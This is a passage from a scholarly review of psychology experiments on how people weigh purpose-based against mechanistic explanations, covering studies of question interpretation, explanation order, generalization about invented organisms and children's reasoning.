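These researchers all looked for people who accept a purpose they should reject. By Wright's condition, rain would be for plants only if it fell because it helps them grow, but it would fall the same way over bare rock. A person who knows the water cycle and therefore denies that rain has this purpose is reasoning well. If hurry or illness then makes the person accept it, knowing the mechanism no longer prevents the false belief.

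These findings don't tell us about true purpose explanations, such as that a fawn's coat camouflages it. Knowing the gene responsible for the camouflage gives people no reason to resist the purpose explanation, so there is no resistance for time pressure to weaken. Shtulman and Lombrozo likewise limit their theory to explanations that contradict each other. They say that holding several complementary explanations needs no special account.

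The Alzheimer's experiment included true purposes, and the healthy adults chose these more readily than the false ones, although they presumably knew more than the patients about how eyes and cars work. This suggests that they were using their knowledge to tell true purposes from false ones, rather than rejecting purposes in general. Learning how eyes work may still make people a little less ready to say what eyes are for. To detect that, an experimenter would have to teach the mechanism to some people and not others, then see whether those who had learned it were slower to accept the true purpose.

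People can also keep a purpose-based explanation that science rejects without feeling any conflict, if they think it explains something the mechanism leaves out. De Smedt and De Cruz cite the Azande of central Africa, who know that termites eat through the supports of a granary and make it collapse. To explain why it fell when certain people were sitting in its shade, they say that someone used witchcraft against them. Knowing about the termites doesn't undermine this explanation, because the Azande don't use witchcraft to explain how the supports gave way.

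## Studies of what question people hear and what order they want the answers in

The Azande can accept both the termites and the witchcraft because the two explain different things about the same collapse. Mechanistic and purpose-based explanations may often be compatible for the same reason. "Why do trees have leaves?" can mean "How did the leaves grow?" or "What are the leaves for?", and answering one doesn't answer the other. People who hear only one of these questions may choose the explanation that answers it without thinking the other explanation is false.

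### The question people hear

*Implicit questions shape information preferences* (Joo, Yousif and Keil, 2020) showed 100 American adults twelve "why" questions, four each about animals, artifacts and nonliving natural things. For each question, participants chose what the person asking really wanted to know. For example, someone who asks why a baking tool is full of holes may want to know how the holes formed or what they are for. Participants chose the purpose question 95 percent of the time for artifacts and 86 percent of the time for animals. For nonliving natural things, such as pointy rocks, they chose the "how" question 87 percent of the time.

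The figure for animals depends on the task. In his chapter for the Schupbach and Glass book, Keil describes a task in which people listed every question the asker might want answered. They still favored purpose questions for artifacts and "how" questions for nonliving things, but for animals they favored neither. Both results could hold, because someone who thinks both questions are likely, but purpose slightly more so, will choose purpose every time when allowed only one answer. So the 86 percent may include many people who also heard a "how" question.

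People can also roughly infer a question from its answer. In a second experiment, which Joo and colleagues called a "jeopardy" task, 100 other adults each read six purpose answers and six mechanistic ones, and wrote the questions that might have led to them without using the word "why". One purpose answer was that the mononykus, a small dinosaur, has a long tail so that it can keep its balance when it runs. The researchers scored a purpose question as 1, a "how" question as −1 and anything else as 0. Total scores averaged 1.42 for the purpose answers and −1.74 for the mechanistic ones, a clear difference, but a perfect match would have given 6 and −6.

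In a third experiment, another 100 adults saw no "why" question and only said which of the two specific questions they would rather have answered. They chose purpose 92 percent of the time for artifacts and 75 percent of the time for animals, and "how" 80 percent of the time for nonliving things. Joo and colleagues suggest that people may prefer purpose explanations before they hear any explanation, because they want to know what things are for. Someone who comes across a strange machine can do more with knowing that it makes coffee than with an account of its insides. On this view, a person who picks the purpose over the mechanism may have no doubts about the mechanism.

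The experiments don't show whether people interpret the question before or after they form a belief about purpose. Someone who thinks that rocks have no purpose will assume that a sensible person asking about rocks wants to know how they formed. Beliefs about purposes may therefore determine which question people hear. Joo and colleagues also suggest that hurried adults accept false purposes because they find information about purposes attractive. That explanation is harder to believe for things like the sun, since their own participants mostly wanted to know "how" about nonliving nature, at least when they weren't in a hurry.

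Joo, Yousif and Keil (2022), in *Understanding "Why"*, later tested the idea more strictly in a series of experiments with 880 people. They found that people endorsed purpose answers that fitted the implied question even when those answers were explicitly non-causal. Under Wright's condition, such an answer doesn't explain why the thing is there. So a person who agrees that trees produce oxygen "so that animals can breathe" may only be saying what the oxygen is good for, and can still say it after learning how photosynthesis works. Joo, Yousif and Knobe (2023), in *Teleology beyond explanation*, likewise distinguish believing that a thing has a purpose from believing that the purpose explains it. Learning the mechanism could lead people to stop accepting the purpose as an explanation while still believing that the thing has that purpose.

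Findings from everyday conversation look different from those of the forced-choice experiments. For *Why Things Happen*, Kelemen, Callanan and colleagues (2005) interviewed Mexican-descent mothers over two weeks about the questions their preschool children had asked. Most of the questions could have been requests for either a cause or a purpose, and parents generally answered with causes. The children asked more about living things and social life than about artifacts or nonliving nature, so the use of rocks in Joo and colleagues' experiments can't explain the difference. But a mother may have heard both questions and answered with a cause because that was the answer she knew.

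### Two kinds of "how"

The "how" questions about the tail, the rocks and the baking tool are all about how something came to be, or its etiological mechanism. People may find that less interesting than a constitutive mechanism, which explains how a thing works now. In *What is a 'mechanism'?*, Joo and colleagues compared the two by showing 100 adults twelve short animations and asking, for each, which of two questions they would rather have answered. For an owl twisting its neck almost all the way around, the choice was between how the twisting works and where such a neck came from. For animals, artifacts and nonliving things, people preferred the question about how the process works, though the preference was weaker for nonliving things.

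Another 100 adults chose between two explanations of each animation. For the owl, the constitutive explanation was that its neck bones have large openings, so its veins and arteries can slide through without breaking. The other was that the openings grew larger as the bones grew, and the veins and arteries then grew through them. People again found the constitutive explanations more informative in all three domains, though this time the preference was weakest for artifacts. The animations may have contributed to the preference, since people who see an owl twisting its neck tend to wonder about the twisting.

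This preference could explain why some psychologists report that people love mechanisms and others report that people prefer purposes. According to Joo and colleagues, studies reporting a love of mechanisms tend to describe working parts, such as the pump that pushes cooling liquid through a refrigerator's pipes. Kelemen's studies, in which purposes did well, tended to describe origins. One explained the mononykus's long tail by saying that its feathers were big and stuck out from behind its body. In *Understanding 'How'*, Joo, Yousif and Keil (2021) tested both kinds of mechanism against purposes and found that constitutive mechanisms generally did better. So people who choose a purpose over a mechanism may be rejecting an account of origins, and might have chosen the mechanism if it had described how the thing works.

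### Function before mechanism, and the whole before its parts

While these experiments made people choose between the two kinds of information, McCarthy and Keil (2022), in *A Right Way to Explain?*, asked how the two should go together. In their first study, 160 adults each considered one machine or one part of an animal or plant, and decided whether a teacher should first teach what it is for or how it works. Some saw the content of the two lessons, and others saw only a description of each kind of lesson. Their regression implies that about nine in ten chose function first. The preference did not differ significantly between machines and living parts, or between lesson content and descriptions.

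McCarthy and Keil tested whether people had chosen function only because they like it better. They gave 320 other adults a single explanation containing both function and mechanism, and asked them to rate the order of the information from 1 to 100. Explanations that began with the function scored about 18 points higher than those that began with the mechanism. Since both versions included both kinds of information, liking function better can't explain the gap.

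McCarthy and Keil suspected that the preference had little to do with function itself. A car engine's function is what it does for the car, while its mechanism involves its pistons and spark plugs, so an explanation that begins with the function also begins with the whole and then moves to its parts. In two further studies, each with 80 adults, they removed all mention of functions and mechanisms and marked the parts of each thing in different colors. People wanted to hear about the whole before a part, and about a part before its subparts.

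The last two studies, again with 80 adults each, set the two preferences against each other. People had no clear preference between hearing first how the whole thing works or what one of its parts is for. But they wanted to hear how the whole works before hearing what a part of a part is for. If people simply preferred function to mechanism, they would have wanted the function first both times, so they seem mainly to want explanations to run from the top down. McCarthy and Keil (2023) later published work under the same title in *Cognition*.

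The first of these two studies may have found no preference because explaining how a whole machine works largely means saying what its parts do. The mechanism of the whole and the function of a part would then have been nearly the same answer. Cummins's account of functions also implies this overlap. People who think of machines and bodies this way have no reason to drop one explanation when they learn the other.

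### What learners get from each kind of explanation

People's preferred order does not seem to help them learn. In *Strong but wrong*, McCarthy, Courtney and Keil (2024) tested 96 adults on one of four things: a laser welder, a power steering system, a fish's swim bladder or a lightning bug's light organ. Some learned the function first, some learned the mechanism first and some had no lesson. All then answered three multiple-choice questions about function and three about mechanism. Those who had a lesson averaged 2.83 correct answers on function and 2.16 on mechanism, compared with about 1.1 on each for those who had none.

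The order of the lesson made no significant difference to either score. If anything, people who began with the mechanism did slightly better on the mechanism questions. The function scores were so close to the maximum of 3 that a better order could hardly have raised them, but the mechanism scores had room to rise. An earlier study by McCarthy, Betz and Keil also found no benefit from putting function first. A good order may still make an explanation more pleasant to hear.

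The same researchers tested whether people think that knowing how something works implies knowing what it is for. They asked 60 adults how strongly they agreed with pairs of statements about a machine or a body part. Participants agreed more strongly that someone who knows how it works also knows what it is for than they did with the reverse. They also thought that knowing how it works shows greater knowledge, takes more intelligence and is harder to acquire than knowing what it is for. These participants saw knowledge of a mechanism as an addition to knowledge of a purpose.

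Children are less likely than adults to assume that someone who knows how a thing works also knows what it is for. In McCarthy, Courtney and Keil (2024), *Children's unexpected inferences across knowledge types*, children aged six to nine and adults heard about pairs of twins. One twin knew what a thing was for and the other knew how it worked. Every age group thought the second twin knew more. When asked which twin knew both, adults picked the second twin in about 2.2 of 3 cases on average, while children picked each twin about equally often.

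To find out what people can really infer, McCarthy and colleagues taught them only one kind of information and tested them on both. The 80 adults in this experiment did better than chance, which was 0.75 correct answers out of 3, on everything:

| What adults learned | Function questions right (of 3) | Mechanism questions right (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Function only | 2.75 | 1.97 |
| Mechanism only | 2.13 | 2.34 |

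In a similar experiment with 125 children, some of whom had no lesson, those who learned only the mechanism did about as well on function questions as those who learned only the function. One function question was whether the swim bladder helps a fish stay still in the water or stay warm. Children found it harder to infer the mechanism from the function. After learning only the function, eight- and nine-year-olds did better than chance on mechanism questions, but six- and seven-year-olds did not.

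The beeping box with a timer inside gave a reason to expect this. When a mechanism is the means to a function, seeing the mechanism provides evidence about the function. People who know that a fish rises or sinks as its swim bladder changes size can work out that the bladder helps it stay at one depth. However, the test couldn't detect doubt about whether a part had a function, because every question about function assumed that there was one. A learner who had come to think that the swim bladder was for nothing would still have had to choose an answer. The pictures that accompanied the lessons may also have given away some answers, although in the earlier experiment, adults who saw pictures without a lesson did no better than chance.

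### Keil's case for cooperation

Keil argues in his 2023 chapter that mechanistic and functional explanations usually complement each other. He says people overestimate how often the two conflict, much as they overestimate crime, because conflicts are striking and people like to talk about them. His main evidence is the structure of good explanations of machines and organs. An explanation of a thresher, for example, starts with its function, separating grain from straw, then breaks the machine into parts and describes how they act on one another. Many of the parts have names that give their functions, such as "feeding chute" and "straw outlet". Each part can have its own mechanism, made of smaller parts with their own functions.

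An exception shows how strong the habit is. A boat designer may accidentally add a bump to a hull and find that the boat goes faster, but not know how the bump helps. Keil observes that people then put enormous effort into finding out.

Keil also thinks that most people's explanations are too sketchy to conflict. Adults overestimate how well they can explain a zipper or a flushing toilet, and discover the gaps only when they try. In experiments by Keil and colleagues, people who argued to win tended to think that one side was simply right, while people who argued to learn saw some truth in both. Keil suspects that aims affect explanations in the same way, and that people who treat a discussion as a contest fill in the gaps in ways that make the explanations conflict. Nobody had tested this when he wrote.

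His account depends on the difference between teleological explanations and protofunctional ones, which mention no agents, goals or purposes. People can ask what an eyelid is for without thinking of a designer, but they can't easily do so when they ask about a camera's lens cap. A biologist's explanation of how eyelids evolved rules out a designer but doesn't conflict with the protofunctional explanation.

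"What is a tiger for?" sounds strange even to people who readily say what a tiger's teeth are for. Keil proposes that the question is odd because the answer would be the same for every living thing, to survive and reproduce, but he says this needs more evidence. In a study he cites by Greif and colleagues, young children asked about purpose much more often for unfamiliar artifacts than for animals, but equally often for the parts of each.

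Keil has a table showing which kinds of explanation suit living things, artifacts, nonliving nature and institutions such as money or a legal system. He notes that experiments support some of his judgments and that others are speculative, but he doesn't label each one. The bracketed labels here come from comparing his judgments with the studies he describes.

| Kind of explanation | Living things | Artifacts | Nonliving nature | Institutions |
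|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protofunctional | Suits parts, not whole organisms (some data) | Odd when it implies no designer (conjecture) | Mostly odd (some data) | Suits those that arose without a plan (conjecture) |
| Teleological | Odd (conjecture) | Suits, except for some by-products (some data) | Very odd (some data) | Suits planned ones very well (conjecture) |
| How it works now | Suits (some data) | Suits (some data) | Sometimes odd (mixed data) | Usually odd (conjecture) |
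| How an individual one comes to be | Suits (conjecture) | Suits (conjecture) | Mostly odd (conjecture) | Perhaps odd (conjecture) |
| How the kind arose historically | Suits (conjecture) | Perhaps suits (conjecture) | Varies (conjecture) | Suits, but differently for planned and unplanned ones (conjecture) |

Even the judgments with data behind them have only indirect support. Studies of "why" questions show that people expect purposes for artifacts and animals but not for rocks, and Greif and colleagues' result supports the contrast between whole animals and their parts. Neither finding shows whether people had a designer in mind, which is what distinguishes the first two rows. People's preference for constitutive mechanisms over etiological ones supports the third row. For nonliving things, that preference was weaker than for animals when people chose between questions, but equally strong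 when they chose between explanations. Preferring constitutive mechanisms also doesn't mean that people find etiological ones odd.

The last two rows separate an individual's history from the history of its kind, which none of these experiments did. Keil cites research showing that people reason about institutions differently from the other three kinds of thing, but cites none on which explanations suit institutions.

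Keil also allows for exceptions. In an informal survey of how physics teachers explain neutrons, some said that the "purpose" of neutrons is to let protons stay together in the nucleus even though they repel each other. More called this the neutrons' "function", and many called it their "role". Keil takes "role" as a way to imply a purpose without appearing to. If he is right, even experts find a functional explanation useful for nonliving things when one part keeps a larger whole stable.

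### The diamond example

According to the table, a teleological explanation and a constitutive mechanism should clash when they apply to the same natural object, but not when they apply to the same artifact. In Keil's example, the claim that someone designed a diamond to be hard enough to wear without getting scratched clashes with the explanation that its chemical bonds make it hard if the diamond is natural, but not if it is synthetic.

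The design claim is false for natural diamonds, but not because of their bonds, since someone who had never heard of the bonds would have just as good a reason to reject it. At most, hearing about the bonds reminds people that natural processes were enough. The manufacturer of a synthetic diamond uses the bonds to get a stone that won't scratch, so an explanation that mentions both the bonds and their purpose tells people more than either does alone.

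Small changes to the example show that whether a thing is natural or artificial doesn't determine whether a design explanation is true either. If a factory makes diamonds only because they conduct heat well, the diamonds are artifacts and their hardness comes from the same bonds, but nobody made them hard so that people could wear them. Someone who believes that God made natural diamonds for jewelry can accept both the bonds and the purpose as explanations of a mined stone's hardness. The design explanation depends on whether someone wanted the property, and whether the thing is natural or artificial is a clue to that. Keil offers the original example as an intuition and reports no ratings of it.

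### When both explanations are acceptable, and the problem of artifacts

These studies suggest that people will accept both explanations if the mechanism shows how the thing performs its function and the function doesn't require a designer they don't believe in. It also helps if they can answer both of the questions that "why" may mean. Most of the evidence for this is indirect. McCarthy and Keil's participants came closest to judging the two together, because they rated explanations that contained both, but they rated the order of the parts rather than whether both were true.

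Heussen found that people discounted functional explanations only for artifacts. This is surprising, because almost everyone takes a question about an artifact to be asking what it is for. The preference for hearing the function first can't explain the result, because it was about as strong for parts of living things as for machines.

The kind of mechanism might explain why the doubt arose with artifacts in particular. Heussen's mechanisms may have told people how a feature got there, as "it was cut with something sharp" does for the holes in the baking tool. In Keil's scheme, the function of an artifact's feature depends on what a designer wanted, so a history that doesn't mention this gives people room to doubt the function. The function of an animal's part needs no designer, so mentioning a gene doesn't cast doubt on it. The idea that people treat the mechanism as a rival cause lacks a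 reason for this difference, and this account would supply one. But if the mechanisms described how the things work, the drop conflicts with the claim that such explanations work together with purpose-based ones.

Another possibility is that the mechanism changes which question people think they are answering. People normally take "why" to ask about an artifact's purpose, so a mechanistic answer suggests that the asker wanted something else, which makes the purpose seem irrelevant. For animals, people list questions about purpose and mechanism about equally often, so a mechanistic answer is not surprising. The jeopardy experiment shows that people do infer questions from answers, but only loosely.

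People may also value mechanisms more for artifacts. McCarthy and colleagues asked adults whether a teacher with time for only one should teach how something works or what it is for. Adults asked about a body part preferred the function, while those asked about a machine leaned toward the mechanism, though not significantly. The difference between the two groups was significant. A change in the question, or a greater interest in how machines work, would make people rate an artifact's purpose lower without believing in it any less. Only the explanation based on the designer's intention predicts that they would come to doubt the purpose.

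## Categorization and generalization tasks

People can accept two explanations of the same thing and still rely on only one when they meet something new. Suppose a woman learns that a kind of mushroom is poisonous. If she thinks of the poison as the product of a certain metabolic process, she may be wary of other mushrooms with that process. If she thinks of it as a defense against animals that eat mushrooms, she may be wary of other mushrooms that face the same animals. The example comes from *Explanation and inference* (Lombrozo and Gwynne, 2014), a study of property generalization, which means inferring that a property known in one case also holds in a new case.

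These tasks build on an experiment by Sloman, who found that people generalize more readily when one explanation covers both cases. After reading that many furniture movers have trouble financing a house, people thought it more likely that many secretaries do too, since a modest income explains both. Reading that many furniture movers have bad backs gave people less reason to think that many secretaries do, because movers hurt their backs by lifting and secretaries by sitting.

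### Classifying an invented flower

In 2009, Lombrozo asked 96 Berkeley students to read about an invented category, such as a flower called a holing. Holings usually have "brom compounds" in their stems, which make them bend over as they grow. Bending lets their pollen brush onto the fur of field mice, which spread it. The students first answered "Why do holings typically bend over?" They then estimated how likely a flower was to be a holing if it bends but has no brom compounds, and if it has the compounds but stands straight. Other students read about animals or artifacts with the same causal structure, such as a refrigerator that turns off in cold weather.

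Ahn and others had found that people who classify things give more weight to features that come earlier in a causal chain, so they should favor the flower with the compounds. Students who explained the bending only by its cause did, rating the item with the cause 14 points (out of 100) more likely to belong to the category than the item with the effect. Students who mentioned the function rated it 15 points less likely. When students had to pick one of the two, 62 percent of those who gave only the cause picked the item with the cause, compared with 47 percent of those who gave the function, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

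For natural kinds, 83 percent of the students who gave a function also mentioned the cause, compared with 17 percent for artifacts. Yet functional and mechanistic explainers differed in their classifications by about as much for natural kinds (28 points) as for artifacts (32 points). The classifications show that function still mattered more than cause to the students who gave a function for natural kinds, which a count of the explanations they mentioned would not reveal.

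These students chose their own explanations, so perhaps those who already thought bending was important were more likely to mention what it does. In a second experiment, Lombrozo therefore left the function out of the description and also asked half of the 192 students what purpose the bending might serve. Of the students asked this, 81 percent gave a functional explanation, compared with 1 percent of the others. The students asked about purpose were also less likely to pick the item with the cause (55 percent compared with 71 percent).

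This change came mostly from the students' higher separate estimates for the item with the effect, the bending flower. Asking about a purpose raised the average estimate for that item from 41 to 51.5, and lowered the average for the item with the cause, the flower with the compounds, from 55.5 to 50.5.

### The narp experiments

Lombrozo and Gwynne asked 252 American adults to each read about one invented organism or artifact, such as the narp, a plant whose speckled pattern comes from a gene called XP2 and attracts pollinating butterflies. After reading both facts, participants explained "in a sentence" why narps have the pattern.

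Participants then learned about two more speckled plants. Tomas have the same gene as narps, but their pattern provides camouflage. Laks have a different gene, but their pattern attracts butterflies. Participants learned, for example, that narps have dense speckles, and rated from 1 to 9 how likely it was that tomas and laks have dense speckles too. They did the same for high contrast and a reddish color. The average rating for tomas measures generalization by shared mechanism, and the average for laks measures generalization by shared function.

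For organisms, 52 percent of people gave only a functional explanation, 27 percent gave only a mechanistic one and 21 percent gave both. For artifacts, the figures were 76, 19 and 5 percent. The scarcity of double explanations may not reflect competition, because people had only one sentence to write and had all just read that the pattern has both a cause and a function.

People who gave a functional explanation, alone or with a mechanistic one, rated generalizations by shared function about 0.9 points higher than people who did not. This held for both organisms and artifacts. People who gave a mechanistic explanation rated generalizations by shared mechanism only about 0.3 points higher than people who did not, and this difference was not statistically significant.

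Lombrozo and Gwynne had not expected this asymmetry. They suggest that people may have understood attracting butterflies better than they understood an unfamiliar gene. Alternatively, mentioning the gene may reveal little about how someone thinks, because whatever produces a pattern nearly always helps to explain it. Mentioning the butterflies as an explanation reveals more, because a useful effect doesn't always explain the thing that has it. The asymmetry also makes it less likely that people were just trying to give ratings that matched their explanations, since that should have affected both kinds of explanation equally.

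To test for competition, Lombrozo and Gwynne correlated the two generalization scores. If relying on shared functions kept people from relying on shared mechanisms, people who scored high on one should have scored low on the other. The correlation was close to zero (0.05), and they concluded that there was no evidence of competition.

### What the correlation can miss

On average, people who mentioned the mechanism in their explanations generalized less by shared function than people who did not (5.19 against 5.99 for organisms, and 5.49 against 6.39 for artifacts). We would expect this difference if mechanistic explanations made people rely less on function.

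But everyone gave at least one explanation, so the people who didn't mention the mechanism had all mentioned the function. The lower scores of the mechanistic explainers may therefore come from the many among them who gave no functional explanation, and not from anything the mechanism did. People who gave both explanations can help to separate these possibilities. Their averages follow, approximately, from the ones that Lombrozo and Gwynne published:

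| Explanation given | Organisms: shared mechanism | Organisms: shared function | Artifacts: shared mechanism | Artifacts: shared function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism only (35 and 24 people) | 5.62 | 4.97 | 6.26 | 5.35 |
| Both (26 and 6 people) | about 4.9 | about 5.5 | about 6.9 | about 6 |
| Function only (65 and 96 people) | 4.80 | 5.99 | 6.34 | 6.39 |

For organisms, people who gave both a mechanistic and a functional explanation relied on shared functions less than people who gave only a functional one. This hints that mentioning a mechanism, such as a gene, made people rely less on function, but 26 people are too few to settle it. We can learn almost nothing from the six people who gave both explanations for artifacts.

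The evidence of competition is clearer in the other direction. For organisms, people who gave a functional explanation relied less on shared mechanisms than people who did not (4.82 versus 5.62), a result that Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld also emphasize. There was no such drop for artifacts. Heussen, by contrast, found discounting only for artifacts, where people gave less weight to the function.

The correlation of 0.05 also pools organisms and artifacts, which hides a difference between them. The average of a person's two scores varies less from person to person if the scores trade off than if they are unrelated, because high scores cancel low ones. For organisms, the standard deviation of this average was 1.06, compared with about 1.19 expected for unrelated scores, which implies a correlation of about −0.2. For artifacts, it was 1.32, compared with about 1.22 expected, which implies a correlation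 of about +0.2. These weak correlations nearly cancel out in the pooled figure. So there was a slight trade-off for organisms, the same domain in which functional explainers relied less on the mechanism.

Differences in how people use a scale can also hide a trade-off. Someone who thinks speckled plants are all much alike, or who likes high numbers, will rate both tomas and laks highly. With enough people like this, the two ratings would be positively correlated even if each person gave less weight to the gene whenever they thought about the butterflies.

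Lombrozo and Gwynne avoided these problems in their second experiment by choosing which explanation people received. They gave 484 people the same facts as before, then told some that narps have a speckled pattern because of the XP2 gene and others that narps have it to attract butterflies. Generalization by shared function averaged 6.07 after functional explanations and 5.69 after mechanistic ones. Generalization by shared mechanism hardly differed (5.57 and 5.67). The correlation between the two scores was +0.21, so people who generalized more on one basis also tended to generalize more on the other.

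Stressing the function therefore did not noticeably reduce people's use of the mechanism. It is less clear whether stressing the mechanism reduced their use of the function. The mechanistic sentence may have lowered the function scores, which would be competition, or the functional sentence may have raised them. Distinguishing these would require a group that read the facts without either sentence. Function scores in the first experiment averaged 5.89 across the two domains, about halfway between 5.69 and 6.07, which would fit a small effect of each sentence. But those participants had written their own explanations first, so they aren't a neutral comparison.

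After two items of this kind, participants explained two new items themselves. Those who had read functional explanations gave fewer mechanistic ones, an average of 0.68 out of a possible 2, compared with 1.00 among those who had read mechanistic explanations. They also gave more functional explanations, 1.51 compared with 1.23. This effect carried over between organisms and artifacts, with no reliable evidence that it was weaker across domains than within them. The type of explanation participants had read affected generalization only slightly. The largest difference was in generalization by shared mechanism, which averaged 5.46 after functional explanations and 5.71 after mechanistic ones, and it was of borderline statistical significance.

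People who had just read several mechanistic explanations less often mentioned what a new item's feature was good for, although they had read about it. People may thus answer a "why" question mechanistically after reading such explanations without having any new doubts about purposes.

### Children's explanations and guesses

Adults also match generalizations to explanations when they reason about real animals. Vasil, Ruggeri and Lombrozo (2022), in *When and how children use explanations to guide generalizations*, describe an experiment in which adults were asked what else might contain a substance found in ducks. People who thought the substance protects ducks from the cold tended to suggest other birds, while those who thought ducks get it from their food tended to suggest animals connected to ducks in other ways, such as their predators.

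To see when this ability appears, Vasil and colleagues tested 108 children aged four to seven. In one trial, children learned that an object called a dax has special tape on one side, which makes it sticky, so that it can pick up marbles. A puppet known for saying both smart and silly things then explained why a dax is sticky. The puppet mentioned the tape, the marbles or just that it is a dax, and the child rated the explanation. Next, the experimenter brought out a closed box with a card giving one fact about the object inside, such as that it can pick up marbles. The child guessed whether the object was sticky and said how sure they were, which gave a score from 1 to 4.

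Children were more confident that the hidden object was sticky when the card matched the puppet's explanation. Among six- and seven-year-olds given a card about the function, confidence averaged 3.72 after a functional explanation and 3.22 after any other. With a card about the cause, it averaged 3.72 after a mechanistic explanation and 3.15 after any other. Four- and five-year-olds showed little or no such difference, but the two age groups did not differ reliably. Vasilyeva, Ruggeri and Lombrozo had concluded in an earlier conference paper, which appears to report the same 108 children, that children start to use explanations in this way by age six or seven, but the later analysis supports this only tentatively.

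Older and younger children scored about the same after a matching explanation, but the older children became less confident after an explanation that did not match. An explanation may therefore work partly by leading children to disregard other connections they have just learned, which would be a form of competition. However, the explanations that didn't match included "because it is a dax", so we can't attribute the drop in function-based guesses to mechanisms alone. No child guessed without first hearing an explanation, and Vasil and colleagues leave open whether a matching explanation encourages a generalization or a different one discourages it.

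In *Young children's learning and generalization of teleological and mechanistic explanations*, Lombrozo, Bonawitz and Scalise (2018) tested whether children can learn a style of explanation from examples. They showed 60 four- and five-year-olds pictures of five natural things on a planet called Bizorm. Some children heard purpose-based explanations, such as that the caves are dark so that animals can hide in them. Others heard mechanistic explanations, such as that the caves are dark because they have no holes for light to shine through. A third group heard only "Wow, look at this!" The children then explained new pictures of the same things, followed by new things on Earth, such as a river and a volcano.

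The children learned both kinds of explanation and extended them to new things equally well. If young children were strongly inclined to see purposes everywhere, they should have found the mechanisms harder to learn. Kelemen had less success when she described a physical process to children, but she gave them only one example, while the children in this experiment heard five.

However, each child heard only one kind of explanation, so none had to keep a purpose in mind while learning a mechanism. When the children later had to choose between a purpose and a mechanism, they picked the purpose about half the time, and the kind of explanation they had heard earlier made no reliable difference. Lombrozo and colleagues suspect that some children changed their answers because the experimenter seemed to be asking the same question again.

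### Romeo and the iron filings

Functions and goals support different inferences from mechanisms because they concern where a process ends up, while mechanisms concern how it gets there. In William James's comparison, a barrier stops iron filings drawn to a magnet because their path is fixed, but it doesn't stop Romeo, because only his end is fixed and "the path may be modified indefinitely".

The psychologist Fritz Heider called this property equifinality, meaning that the outcome stays the same while the means vary. Lombrozo (2010), in *Causal–explanatory pluralism*, reasoned that people who are thinking about a goal should care less about how a cause is physically connected to its effect. In one of the stories she used to test this, Alice throws a juggling ball at the "on" button of a stereo. While the ball is in the air, Bob starts to pull out the power cord, but Carol stops him by stepping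 on it. The ball hits the button and the music starts.

Both Alice and Carol were needed for the music to start, but only Alice's ball touched the stereo. Sixty-four people rated how appropriate it was to say that each of the two caused the music to start. They rated Alice and Carol about equally when both acted deliberately, but rated Alice higher when both acted by accident.

Lombrozo also tested whether people simply give more credit to anyone who wants an outcome, by randomly assigning 239 other people to different versions of the stories. In one version, Alice and Carol want the music to start, but the thought of acting makes them so nervous that Alice drops the ball and Carol stumbles onto the cord. They still have the goal, but it no longer explains well what they did. Characters in Carol's position received an average rating of 3.88 out of 6 in this version and 4.59 when they acted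 normally, while those in Alice's position received 4.75 and 4.94. So having a goal was not enough to make Carol a full cause. This result came mainly from a second story, about an order for office supplies, and was not significant for the stereo story alone.

Functions had a similar but smaller effect. Lombrozo gave 192 people stories about artifacts or living things, including one about a shrimp that eats three foods. Food A contains a chemical that makes the shrimp's skin reflect ultraviolet light. Food B contains a chemical that would prevent this, and food C contains one that blocks B's effect. Like Carol, C only removes an obstacle. People were more willing to call C a cause if they also read that reflecting the light helps the shrimp control its temperature, and that shrimp evolved to eat A and C for this reason. They still rated A higher than C.

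The goal or function did not make the direct physical cause seem less of a cause in either case. Alice's rating did not drop when people could explain her throw by what she wanted, and A's did not drop when reflecting light had a function. Instead, people treated physical contact as less important. This differs from discounting, in which the mechanism or the function would lose support. These experiments provide weaker evidence than the narp experiments about the effect of an explanation on its own, because the people who could use a goal or function had also read different facts.

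### What people can't predict without the purpose

Mechanisms and functions, like Dennett's stances, are useful for different predictions. In her 2009 article, Lombrozo notes that knowing the function of a computer's power button is enough to predict what pressing it will do, but not what will happen if the computer runs in a magnetic field.

In practice, people can predict that Romeo will find a way to Juliet only if they know his goal. If they knew only how his legs were moving as he walked toward her, they would have no reason to expect him to climb a wall. Someone with a complete account of his brain and muscles might predict the climb, but nobody has such an account, and it would have to be worked out again for every new obstacle. Even infants predict actions from goals. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld describe experiments in which infants who had watched a person reach for something expected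 the next reach to have the same goal, even if the hand had to move in a different direction. One-year-olds also expected someone with a goal to take the most direct route available.

People can make similar predictions about artifacts from their functions. Someone who knows that an alarm clock is for waking people can guess that it may have a battery in case the power fails, and can expect a clock with completely different parts to make a noise at the time they set. Knowing how the first clock is wired would not support either prediction.

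However, a function is a less reliable guide than a goal. Lombrozo points out that a person can respond to an unforeseen obstacle, while an artifact or a biological trait can only do what its designer or natural selection has equipped it to do. For example, Romeo will look for a ladder if he can't reach Juliet, but a fawn keeps its spots even on fresh snow, where they don't camouflage it.

In the narp experiments, people's ratings were 0.38 points lower on a 9-point scale when their attention moved from the function to the mechanism. But everyone still knew that the speckles attract butterflies. A person who had stopped believing this would have much less reason to expect laks to resemble narps, so their ratings should drop further.

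The experiments also can't show whether anyone's predictions got worse, because questions about an invented plant have no right answers. The function may be the better guide to some properties and the gene to others. If speckles attract butterflies by being easy to see, laks probably have high-contrast speckles too, while the reddish color may depend more on the gene. Lombrozo and Gwynne averaged the ratings for all three properties, so it isn't clear whether people made such distinctions.

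Some evidence suggests that people choose between explanations according to what they need to predict. In another experiment Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld describe, people rated mechanistic explanations more highly when they expected to draw inferences from mechanisms, and functional explanations more highly when they expected to draw inferences from functions. Someone repairing an alarm clock may therefore ignore its purpose while tracing a fault in the circuit, then think of that purpose again when setting the alarm. They lose the predictions that depend on the purpose only if they come to doubt it, or if the habit of thinking about circuits keeps them from recalling it when they need it.

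## How people explain human behavior: reasons and causal histories

People explain one another's behavior all the time without prompting from experimenters, so psychologists can collect and sort these explanations. When an explanation cites a purpose, it is usually one the person had in mind, like Romeo's, and not a function like camouflage. The psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues have developed what they call a folk-conceptual theory of these explanations and a method of coding them.

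### Four kinds of explanation

The theory starts from the difference between intentional and unintentional behavior. As Malle, Knobe and Nelson explain in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (2007), the same words can explain the two in different ways. If Anne studied all night because she wanted to do well on a test, she chose to study for that reason. If she was nervous because she wanted to do well, the wish caused her nervousness without her choosing it. English sometimes marks the difference in a single verb. Malle (2010), in *The Social and Moral Cognition of Group Agents*, notes that people immediately hear the difference between "I slept in" and "I overslept".

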